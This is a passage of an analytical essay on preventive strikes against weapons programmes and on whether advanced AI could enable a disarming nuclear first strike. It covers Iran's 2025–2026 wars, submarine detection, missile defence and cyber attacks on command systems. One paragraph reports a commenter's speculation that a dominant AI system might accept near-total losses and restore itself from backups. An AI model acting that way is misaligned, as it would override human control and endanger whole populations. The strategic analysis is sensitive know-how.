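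About 4,400 American service members died in the war. Iraq Body Count, which tallies reported deaths, had recorded more than 100,000 violent civilian deaths by the end of 2011. The Survey Group also believed Saddam hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, and a defender of the invasion can point out that removing him ended that possibility. But if he had later tried, the inspectors might have given warning, and air strikes would have done far less harm than the invasion.

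### Agreements made under threat

The United States came close to attacking North Korea in the spring of 1994, when North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs. William Perry, the American defence secretary, had a plan drawn up for a strike. He believed it could wreck the site without spreading radiation, but he expected North Korea to respond with a general war.

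In *The Two Koreas*, the journalist Don Oberdorfer reported that American commanders expected 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first ninety days of a war with North Korea, in addition to civilian casualties. North Korea could inflict these losses with conventional artillery and troops near the border. Defence Secretary William Perry favoured sanctions and reinforcements, while former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and opened the way to the Agreed Framework of October 1994. Under that deal, North Korea froze its plutonium programme under IAEA inspection in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

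The freeze lasted about eight years. It collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. A critic of the deal can fairly say that paying North Korea left it free to become a nuclear state. But a strike might have missed any plutonium that North Korea had already separated, so even if every bomb had hit its target, the strike might have started an enormously destructive war without ending the programme.

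Syria's chemical weapons were a harder target than its reactor, because the army had spread them over many sites and bombing could have released them. In 2012 the Pentagon estimated that securing them would take more than 75,000 troops. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals under the 2013 agreement, and the last of the declared stock left the country in June 2014 without an invasion.

Assad kept some of his capability, however. International investigators blamed his forces for several chemical attacks carried out after the agreement, including the use of the nerve agent sarin in 2017. After his fall in December 2024, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspected that more than 100 sites had been involved in the programme, although Assad had declared 27. The agreement removed a large stockpile at little expense but failed to disarm him. A bombing campaign limited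 to known sites would also have missed the hidden ones.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed years of sanctions, sabotage and threats of attack. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, enriched to at most 3.67 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for weapons-grade uranium. It also gave up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and accepted closer inspection. The Obama administration estimated that the deal would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

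Some of the limits would have expired after ten or fifteen years, and critics thought that Iran would wait them out. Before any of those limits expired, President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, while Iran was still complying. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and in June 2022 it removed all the surveillance equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it would never be able to restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran had made. In June 2024 the uranium stockpile was still growing, according to UN News' *Iran’s uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024), and Iran still refused to readmit several experienced inspectors it had barred.

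The deal with Iran failed for a different reason from the Syrian one. Inspectors could see what Iran was doing at its declared plants, and the main limits held while both sides kept to the bargain. Bas and Coe's bargaining models emphasise the weaker state's commitment problem over the stronger state's, but in this case the stronger state broke its promise first.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran's declared programme was probably the best documented that anyone has ever attacked. Inspectors visited its nuclear facilities almost daily before June 2025, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report to the agency's governing board, lists 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. At 60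 per cent, that amount contains about 265 kg of U-235. The IAEA considers 25 kg of U-235 roughly enough for one bomb, so Iran had material for about ten if it enriched the uranium further.

Evidence that Iran intended to build a weapon was much weaker. Before the war the IAEA had "no indication" of a systematic effort to build one, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. But the agency had long complained about undeclared material and places, and on 12 June 2025 its board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate inspection. Israel attacked the next morning, and the inspectors cancelled the visit. A year later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

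Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Together they hit seven facilities that held nuclear material, including the three enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the strikes devastating and thought they had delayed Iran considerably, but warned that a country with the necessary knowledge can rebuild. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials said enrichment had stopped because of the damage. It also says that the uranium enriched to 60 per cent had probably survived.

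Much of that uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. ThePrint reported that by February 2026 the IAEA and Western governments believed most of it was intact. The attackers had thus destroyed the enrichment machines, which take years to replace, but left uranium that had already been through the hardest part of enrichment. A small hidden plant could finish enriching it.

Iran responded by restricting inspections. In July 2025 it passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September it signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but cancelled it in November after the agency's board passed another resolution against Iran. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), inspectors had still visited every undamaged facility at least once by late February 2026, except a power station in the early stages of construction. They had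 not visited any of the bombed facilities and could only study satellite pictures, which showed vehicles moving regularly around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels.

American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising, and planned technical talks in Vienna for the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and over the next weeks bombs damaged a heavy-water plant, the entrance buildings at Natanz, and a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's working nuclear power station.

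Bushehr is also the only place inspectors have visited since. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reports that on 17 June the two sides signed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive some sanctions. The ceasefire collapsed three weeks later. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes that in September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In November, inspectors still could not account for the 440.9 kg or for another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material.

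The attacks do seem to have kept the known plants out of action. Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. This is evidence of delay, since Iran had more than a year after the first strikes to begin repairs or rebuilding. It is weaker evidence about hidden work, because there may be places the attackers have not found. Iran declared the Isfahan plant the day before the first attack, and centrifuge workshops have been closed to inspectors since 2021.

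In 2025 the United States and its allies knew how much highly enriched uranium Iran had and roughly where it was, but at the end of 2026 they know neither. This is a serious loss for a dominant power that wants to be able to strike again, because it would have to plan every later attack with worse information. Both wars also followed critical findings by the IAEA, and Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attack. With Russia and China, it insists that full inspections can return only after the fighting and threats end and Iran has credible guarantees against further strikes, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. It is hard to see who could give such a guarantee, since attacking during negotiations makes the attacker's next promise less believable.

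The twelve days of war in 2025 killed about a thousand people in Iran and 29 in Israel. The second war has killed far more, with counts for Iran alone ranging from about 3,400 to 7,650. The Pentagon put American military spending on it at $48.3 billion by November. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's energy shipments normally pass. In early December oil still cost well over 30 per cent more than before the war, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*, although Gulf exports had partly recovered.

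António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called the February attack on Iran a "clear miscalculation" and suggested that the United States let Iran keep limited enrichment in exchange for free navigation (The National, *US decision to attack Iran a 'clear miscalculation', says Guterres*, 2026). Trump thinks his naval blockade of Iran makes a deal unnecessary. Iran has listed seven conditions for reopening the strait, which it calls non-negotiable, and Israel has been considering new strikes.

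Nuclear prevention does not deserve all the blame for this, because the attackers also hoped to bring down the Iranian government. But a war meant to stop Iran from one day using a bomb to extort concessions has led it to demand them with sea mines. Planners who consider only the weapon under attack will miss the other ways a cornered state can do harm.

### Do attacks delay proliferation?

Most arguments about prevention rely on two or three famous raids. For a broader view, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, as with North Korea in 1994. They then compared these cases statistically with pairs of states in which neither considered an attack.

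Governments were more likely to attack a state's weapons programme, or seriously consider it, when the two states had a history of violent conflict, the target was very autocratic, or their foreign policy interests differed widely. There was little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held governments back. Fox and colleagues (2020) reran the analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. This rules out a calculation error, but it doesn't test whether other reasonable choices in the analysis would change the result.

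The finding about retaliation is surprising given Perry's experience, but how a study counts attacks may partly explain it. If it treats attacks that leaders considered the same as those they carried out, North Korea in 1994 is a case of a state targeting a nuclear programme, even though the prospect of war helped to prevent the strike. Fear of retaliation may therefore affect the final decision more than the planning, and the final decision is the important one for a dominant AI power.

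That study explains why states attack. In a later paper, *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann examined whether the attacks work. In their account, a strike can slow a programme by destroying plants that the target needs to make bomb material and by making foreign suppliers more reluctant to help replace them. They found some delay in past cases, but the effects were modest and uneven, and they doubted that an attack on Iran would do as well as the more successful ones. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on Braut-Hegghammer's work, likewise accepts that limited strikes may halt a programme for a time. But it warns that states with advanced nuclear skills may take their work underground, and that the attacker may then feel safer than it is.

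Even a perfect list of cases would leave a selection problem, because governments choose which programmes to attack. Suppose that five programmes each depend on one exposed reactor and that bombing would set each back ten years, while five others are dispersed and bombing would set each back only one. If governments bomb only the exposed five, the record will show an average delay of ten years, and a dominant power that used this figure to plan attacks on the other five would expect ten times the delay it would get. Syria's programme in 2007 was close to the exposed kind, but most of the targets left after a power had attacked the easy ones would be closer to the dispersed kind.

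The bias can also run the other way, since governments attack the programmes that frighten them most. Suppose that 60 per cent of frightening programmes produce a weapon if left alone and 40 per cent if bombed, while only 10 per cent of other programmes ever do. Someone who compared the bombed programmes with the less frightening ones that were left alone would find success rates of 40 and 10 per cent, and might conclude that bombing causes proliferation, even though in this example it prevents a third of the weapons that the bombed programmes would otherwise have produced. Fuhrmann and Kreps's results suggest that this bias is real, because they show that attackers single out hostile and autocratic states.

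Researchers can reduce both problems by comparing programmes that were similar before any attack. But there have been so few attacks that there are hardly any close matches, and other events soon interfere. The Gulf War cut short Iraq's nuclear work after the Osirak attack, Syria fell into civil war, and the second attack on Iran came eight months after the first. Nobody can observe what would have happened if Iraq had kept its reactor or if North Korea had lost Yongbyon in 1994.

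The value of delaying a weapons programme also depends on how much harm the weapons would do. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* cites the political scientist John Mueller as a sceptic who thinks the spread of nuclear weapons has had remarkably limited consequences. If he is right, even Israel's small raids achieved little, and the Iraq war was a disaster whatever Saddam had been hiding. Mueller's argument relies on no new nuclear state having used its bombs so far, but that record is short and may be due to luck. The argument would also be much less reassuring about a weapon that a desperate regime could release without being identified.

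## Could advanced AI make a disarming strike reliable?

None of the states attacked in the cases above had a finished nuclear weapon, but a dominant AI power may also face states that do. To disarm such a state, the AI power must find every weapon, reach each one before the owner can use it, destroy or disable it, and intercept anything the owner still manages to launch. Strategists call this a counterforce strike, or a "splendid first strike" if it leaves the enemy nothing to retaliate with.

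Well before today's AI systems existed, Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology was making disarming strikes easier. States have long protected their nuclear weapons by hiding them or by hardening them, for example in concrete silos. According to the abstract of a talk also called *The New Era of Counterforce*, more accurate weapons have undercut hardening and better remote sensing has undercut hiding. Critics replied in a 2018 letter, published by the American Physical Society, that Lieber and Press had not compared progress in hiding weapons with progress in finding them. This comparison is just as important for AI, since both hiders and seekers can use it.

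### Finding every weapon

Missile silos are easy to find because they don't move. Submarines, and the trucks that carry many Russian and Chinese missiles, are much harder to find. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, think a combination of new technologies could let a state track both continuously. AI would help by analysing the data. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. China parades its launchers in public, so there are plenty of pictures that could be used to train software to recognise them.

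But a sighting soon goes out of date. If a launcher drives at 40 km/h and a warhead arrives 15 minutes after the last sighting, the launcher may be anywhere within 10 km. If it can drive in any direction, that is an area of about 314 square kilometres, and doubling its speed quadruples the area. The attacker therefore has to watch the launcher until impact or use up warheads bombarding the whole area.

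Navies mostly listen for submarines because seawater blocks radar almost completely, but modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) suggests looking for them from space. In some conditions, radar satellites can see the wake of a moving submarine. Lidar satellites, which measure distance with pulses of light, might detect even a stationary one up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarine.

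That depth looks optimistic. Very clear ocean water absorbs or scatters roughly 2 per cent of light per metre, so only about one part in 3,000 would survive the trip down to 200 metres and back, even if the hull reflected all the light that reached it. At 10 per cent a metre, practically nothing would return, and cheaper satellites would not reduce these losses.

*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez 2026) examines quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. It finds that only AI applied to passive sonar (listening without sending out sound) could improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Pimpale's case is stronger for underwater drones, because a state could offset their short detection range by building a great many. Winter-Levy objects that most such drones have low endurance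 and can't communicate over long distances without revealing their position.

### Reaching and destroying them

A land-based missile takes just under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. That may give the target time to launch its own missiles on warning, before the attack lands. A missile fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 km in 10 minutes, according to Pimpale. AI may help an attacker time the warheads to arrive almost simultaneously, which matters because the first explosion alerts everyone else, but it cannot eliminate the flight time. Drones hidden near the targets would avoid this delay, but the attacker would have to smuggle them in without the enemy discovering any, and keep them powered while they waited.

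Accuracy matters most against silos. The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of its yield. Halving the miss distance is therefore as effective as multiplying the yield by eight, and reducing it from 200 metres to 20 allows a warhead with a thousandth of the yield to do the same job. Pimpale, drawing on Lieber and Press, thinks that small, accurate warheads could reduce the deaths from a counterforce strike from millions to tens of thousands. He considers that death toll well within the range of wars that nations are willing to start.

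But a small warhead works only if the attacker knows exactly where the target is. An attacker who had to bombard hundreds of square kilometres to catch one launcher would need many large warheads, and would lose the advantage of a lower death toll. Accuracy also doesn't help against the deepest bunkers. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025) mentions command bunkers in China, Russia and the United States, at least 700 metres down in solid rock, that could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

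### Intercepting what survives

Missile defence cannot stop a full attack by a major nuclear power, but after a disarming strike it would only have to stop the missiles that survived. Even then, interceptors have to hit objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound and tell warheads from decoys. Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile earlier, during its slower climb, but at any moment most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 orbital interceptors.

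Pimpale expects AI to change the economics of missile defence by the mid-2030s. In his illustration, an enemy missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so defending always costs more than attacking. If AI did most of the engineering and the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. These prices are invented, and the comparison assumes roughly one interceptor per missile. If an enemy launched many missiles together from one place, and each required another 1,600 interceptors in orbit, the defence would cost $160 million per missile even at $100,000 per interceptor. Real intercontinental missiles also cost far more than $1 million, so the defender's disadvantage would be smaller than these figures suggest.

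Pimpale's own evidence doesn't quite support a tenfold saving. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he cites, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and overheads take another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI eliminated both costs, 31 to 51 per cent of spending would remain, so products would become only two or three times cheaper. A tenfold saving would require the remaining costs, mostly of making and launching the hardware, to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent as well. Pimpale's partial answer is that suppliers' prices include engineering too. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

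### How often would nothing survive?

Suppose a state has 50 weapons and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. With 300 weapons and a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each, it is about 74 per cent. The last column below assumes that interceptors stop nine out of ten of the surviving weapons.

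| Weapons | Chance of destroying each | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that none gets through |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 99% | 0.5 | 61% | 95% |
| 300 | 99% | 3 | 5% | 74% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% | 97% |

In the invented comparison between striking and paying, a strike is as good as paying if it has a 94 per cent chance of success. To reach that rate against 300 weapons, an attacker without interceptors would have to destroy each one with a probability of about 0.9998. Interceptors help a great deal in the table because it counts each surviving weapon as a single warhead. But a submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. If one submarine escaped and fired them all, interceptors that stopped 90 per cent would let through about 20.

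Real failures are rarely independent. An attacker can make up for unreliable warheads by aiming several at each target, but they will all miss if the target is somewhere else. Even if location errors were independent and the attacker had a 98 per cent chance of locating each of the defender's 50 weapons, perfect warheads would destroy all 50 only 36 per cent of the time.

A single flaw can also cause attacks on many weapons to fail at once. Suppose the 1 per cent failure rate comes entirely from one flaw, such as recognition software that the defender has learned to fool. The attacker then has a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 50 weapons and a 1 per cent chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors is still half a weapon, but a failed strike now leaves all 50 intact.

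A strike would also miss any weapons at a site the attacker doesn't know about. If there is a 10 per cent chance that such a site exists, the chance of complete success cannot exceed 90 per cent, however good the attacker's weapons are. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of the 50 known weapons, the possible unknown site lowers the chance of complete success from 61 to 54 per cent.

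Strategists disagree about whether a disarming strike is worthwhile if it destroys only part of an arsenal. According to Winter-Levy, the dominant academic view is that even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States, so destroying the rest achieves little. Others, whose view is closer to longstanding American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Their argument is strongest when a nuclear war is coming anyway. A dominant power that strikes to avoid making concessions would be starting the war itself, and losing two cities would be far worse than almost anything a threatener could plausibly demand.

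The acceptable risk also depends on who is striking. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* pointed out that an AI system might accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its own side, because the surviving 1 per cent could restore the lost AIs from backups and rebuild. A dominant AI system that cared only about the final outcome could therefore find a strike attractive at odds that no elected government would accept.

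### Cyber operations and the problem of testing

An attacker could also try to disable the system that detects an attack and transmits the order to retaliate. Pimpale cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI can discover software vulnerabilities. He thinks an attacker could use this ability to confuse or delay a state's early warning, or make its leaders trust the warning less, though he doubts that anyone could hack the warning systems outright.

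Evaluators often measure such skills on practice networks called test ranges. Success on a range is good evidence that an AI system can find flaws and combine them into an attack on software it can reach. A nuclear command system is a much harder target. The American one has more than 150 component systems, and nuclear states use separate networks, different software and sometimes no digital technology. An attacker would probably need to keep its access for a long time without the owner noticing.

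An attacker also couldn't test the attack on the real target, as Winter-Levy explains, because the attempt might look like the start of a nuclear strike. It would have to build a model of the enemy's network, and the model would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the network's design, which is a closely guarded secret. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a method fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. An AI system might run that many quickly against a simulated network. But if the real network has a backup transmitter that the model lacks, the 3,000 successes provide no evidence about what the transmitter would do.

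Even a successful cyber attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may have told the commander to fire back if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter, to trigger retaliation automatically if the leadership appeared to be dead. Winter-Levy therefore suggests that cyber operations might be most useful for delaying the response while the attacker hunts for submarines and launchers.

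### Aschenbrenner and the sceptics

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence would overcome most of these difficulties. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expects better sensors to find even today's quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could get behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He believes a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance and a few months might be enough, although he admits nobody knows the limits of science.

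His examples are less convincing. He compares the effect of superintelligence to the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He also cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders intercepted 99 per cent. Both were overwhelming successes by the standards of conventional war, but at that interception rate, three of 300 nuclear missiles would get through. The coalition in the Gulf War also failed to find most of Iraq's nuclear sites.

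Aschenbrenner's argument depends more on speed than on these examples, because the leading country must turn its scientific lead into working weapons before anyone else can respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani assume that rivals will usually have time to adapt, often with cheap measures such as nets and decoys, and that leaders will not strike unless they are almost certain of success. Lalwani doubts that a president would risk the country by trusting an AI system to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon.

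The evidence from the Cold War is mixed. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green finding that, perhaps from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people commonly acknowledge. The Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, and they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The American advantage lasted for years, but it was never large enough for a disarming strike.

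Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a more dangerous period of this kind could arise if AI went from below human ability to far above it within months. A breakthrough in intelligence analysis might worry them most, because the leading country could apply it to data it already collects and rivals might not notice, though they would certainly notice thousands of new interceptors. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also treats the gap between the rivals' capabilities as decisive, since reaching superintelligence a week early would not give the United States supremacy if China's systems remained nearly as good throughout.

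Edward Geist, of the research organisation RAND, questions whether AI will favour the searcher. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI could make military deception more effective and so act as a "fog of war machine". Geist also thinks some problems in a disarming strike may be too hard to compute even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Geist's argument about deception assumes that the hider also has good AI, or that deceiving is much easier than detecting, so it is least reassuring for a weak state facing a dominant AI power.

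*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* ranks the nuclear powers on this basis. It concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could keep improving its deterrent. Russia has a huge arsenal but can hardly compete in AI, so it might lose influence until it became vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union did. The smaller nuclear states would be the easiest to disarm, because they have fewer weapons and fewer ways to deliver them. Strikes on these states are also the most relevant to blackmail by a weak actor, and the first row of the table suggests that they might eventually become feasible.

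### Weapons that can be copied

A threatener that expected to lose its missiles might choose a weapon that needs no large, recognisable plant. A biological programme can use ordinary laboratories, and it mainly needs to preserve a few vials of a microbe, the microbe's genetic sequence and the people who know how to work with it. Aschenbrenner cites an American assessment that North Korea has a biological weapons programme but only "limited ability" to genetically engineer organisms, and he fears that AI could remove that limit.

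Disarming a state that has a virus is harder than disarming one that has missiles, because if an attacker destroys nine of ten stores of the virus, the state can grow more from the tenth. Interception is also harder, since an outbreak may begin without anyone seeing a launch.

AI models are even easier to copy. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. If a threatener hides copies in ten places and the attacker finds each with probability 0.9, the attacker finds all ten only 35 per cent of the time. With 20 copies, the chance falls to 12 per cent. Ten more missile submarines would cost tens of billions of dollars, while ten more drives cost almost nothing, so even the large savings that Pimpale expects for the attacker would not offset that difference.

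A copied model still needs powerful chips to run, and an attacker could bomb the data centres that hold them. Bombing them would do more against a threatener that needs thousands of copies working at once, for example to run a large cyber campaign, than against one that needs a single copy to help a few biologists. The threatener could also rent computing power abroad, possibly from a company in the dominant power's own country. And if the threatener had already made a virus that the model helped to design, it would still have the virus even if every chip in the country were destroyed.

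## How would weaker actors respond to the prospect of being disarmed?

A government that expects to lose its weapons will try to respond, which makes a disarming strike harder to plan. It may use the weapons early, hide or scatter them, or arrange for them to fire without orders from the capital. It may also look for a protector, build weapons faster, or attack the leader before the leader's advantage is complete. Most of these responses make a disarming strike less likely to work, and some could cause the catastrophe the leader wants to prevent.

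The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), explained how two sides can end up fighting because each fears a surprise attack by the other. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to, and so on.

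Some invented numbers show how this could happen between states. A weak state loses 100 if a stronger one disarms it, and 60 if it fires first and suffers retaliation, so it waits unless it thinks an attack is more than 60 per cent likely. The dominant power loses 20 by striking and 200 if the weak state fires first, so it strikes if it thinks the weak state is more than 10 per cent likely to fire. Suppose a strange radar signal makes the weak state think there is a 30 per cent chance of attack. It still prefers to wait, but the dominant power doesn't know how the weak state has read the signal. If the dominant power sees a 15 per cent chance that the weak state is about to fire, it will strike, and a weak state that foresees this will fire first. If better technology halved the dominant power's loss from striking, it would strike at anything above a 5 per cent chance.

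Fearon doubted that this fear often starts wars, but he was writing about a world without reliable disarming strikes. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry that deterrence might be undermined even if states falsely believed that AI could find warheads and submarines. As nuclear states moved towards hair-trigger alert, they would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously.

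Evidence from Iraq is somewhat reassuring. Iraq had usable chemical weapons in 1991 but did not fire them during six weeks of bombing. The coalition wanted Iraqi forces out of Kuwait and did not march on Baghdad, and the United States had warned that using such weapons would have severe consequences for the regime. Saddam Hussein therefore had something to lose by using them. Iraqi officials later told UN inspectors that commanders had authority to launch chemical and biological missiles if Baghdad came under nuclear attack. A threatener may tolerate the loss of some weapons if it believes its government will survive, but the attacker must convince it of this during the attack.

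### Hiding weapons and letting them fire themselves

Hidden weapons are harder to destroy, but they deter only if the other side knows they exist. Hiding them by moving them also makes them easier to steal. After American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011, Jeffrey Goldberg and Marc Ambinder reported in *The Ally From Hell* that Pakistan was moving nuclear weapons in ordinary vans with little protection, partly to hide them from the United States. If that account is right, Pakistan's fear that the United States would disarm it made the weapons more vulnerable to terrorists.

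A state that expects the first bombs to kill its leaders has a reason to let officers or machines retaliate without orders. In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law also allows North Korea to fire first if it judges that an attack on its leaders or nuclear forces is near. Outsiders don't know what machinery, if any, would carry out the automatic strike, and North Korea benefits if they believe the strike would happen.

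Such arrangements protect against a surprise attack but make errors more dangerous. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. A fully automatic system might have no person to make that judgement. If nine states each had a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in fifty years would be about 36 per cent. A dominant power that frightened its opponents into automating might therefore face a greater danger than the one it hoped to remove.

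Seeking a protector can also make a crisis larger. After the failed American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, Cuba accepted Soviet nuclear missiles, partly to deter another attempt, and the two superpowers nearly went to war over them. The crisis ended when the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles and the United States pledged not to invade Cuba, a pledge it kept through the rest of the Cold War. A small state facing a dominant AI power may have nobody to turn to, because potential protectors would be worried about their own survival.

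### Libya

Libya is the best-known case of a state that gave up its weapons programmes and later lost its government. In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi's government agreed to end its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. That October, the two countries had organised the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya was still years from a bomb, and many of its centrifuge parts were in crates. The most sensitive equipment and documents went to the United States in early 2004. The United States then lifted most of its sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations. Gaddafi got no guarantee that foreign powers would stay out if his people revolted.

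Libyans revolted against Gaddafi in February 2011, and his forces attacked them. The UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and a coalition, soon under NATO command, bombed his army for seven months. Rebels captured and killed him in October.

Within days of the first air strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the United States had used promises of security and better relations to get Libya to disarm, and then attacked it. After a nuclear test in January 2016, North Korean state media named Gaddafi and Saddam Hussein as rulers who had fallen after giving up their nuclear programmes. In spring 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, recommended the "Libya model" for talks with North Korea. Kim Kye-gwan, a senior North Korean diplomat, replied that it was absurd to compare a state that had nuclear weapons with one that had barely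 begun to develop them. Vice President Mike Pence then warned that North Korea might end like Libya if it didn't make a deal.

North Korean officials would have had reason to say these things even if they didn't believe them, because Gaddafi's fall gave them a respectable excuse for keeping their bombs. North Korea had already tested two bombs by the time he fell in 2011, so his fall can't explain why it built them. Without the 2003 agreement, Gaddafi might have faced sanctions, sabotage or an earlier attack, and still had no bomb when the revolt came.

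But the officials' reasoning is hard to dismiss. The rulers who most need persuading to disarm are those who fear revolt, and the Libyan agreement did nothing to ease that fear. In 2011 Gaddafi still had about half of his declared mustard gas, plus some he had hidden from inspectors. He didn't use it, and it didn't deter NATO. A ruler who studied his fate might therefore decide that only a weapon able to devastate the attacker's own country is worth having.

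### Sabotaging the leader first

Weaker states could also try to stop the leader from becoming dominant. Powell's condition for war can apply with the dominant power as the rising side, since the others may prefer a destructive fight now to living at its mercy later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. In their example, two states each get a payoff of 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though these payoffs already include the dangers of racing. If the threat of sabotage cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, a state would prefer to hold back if it expected its rival to do the same, but it would still race if it expected its rival to race.

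In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy based on sabotage, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, states expect their rivals to sabotage any aggressive attempt to gain sole control of the most powerful AI, which should deter them from trying. Other states would have a reason to intervene whether they expected a rival to keep control of a superintelligence, which could let it dominate them, or to lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought such a situation was already emerging and wanted governments to make it more stable.

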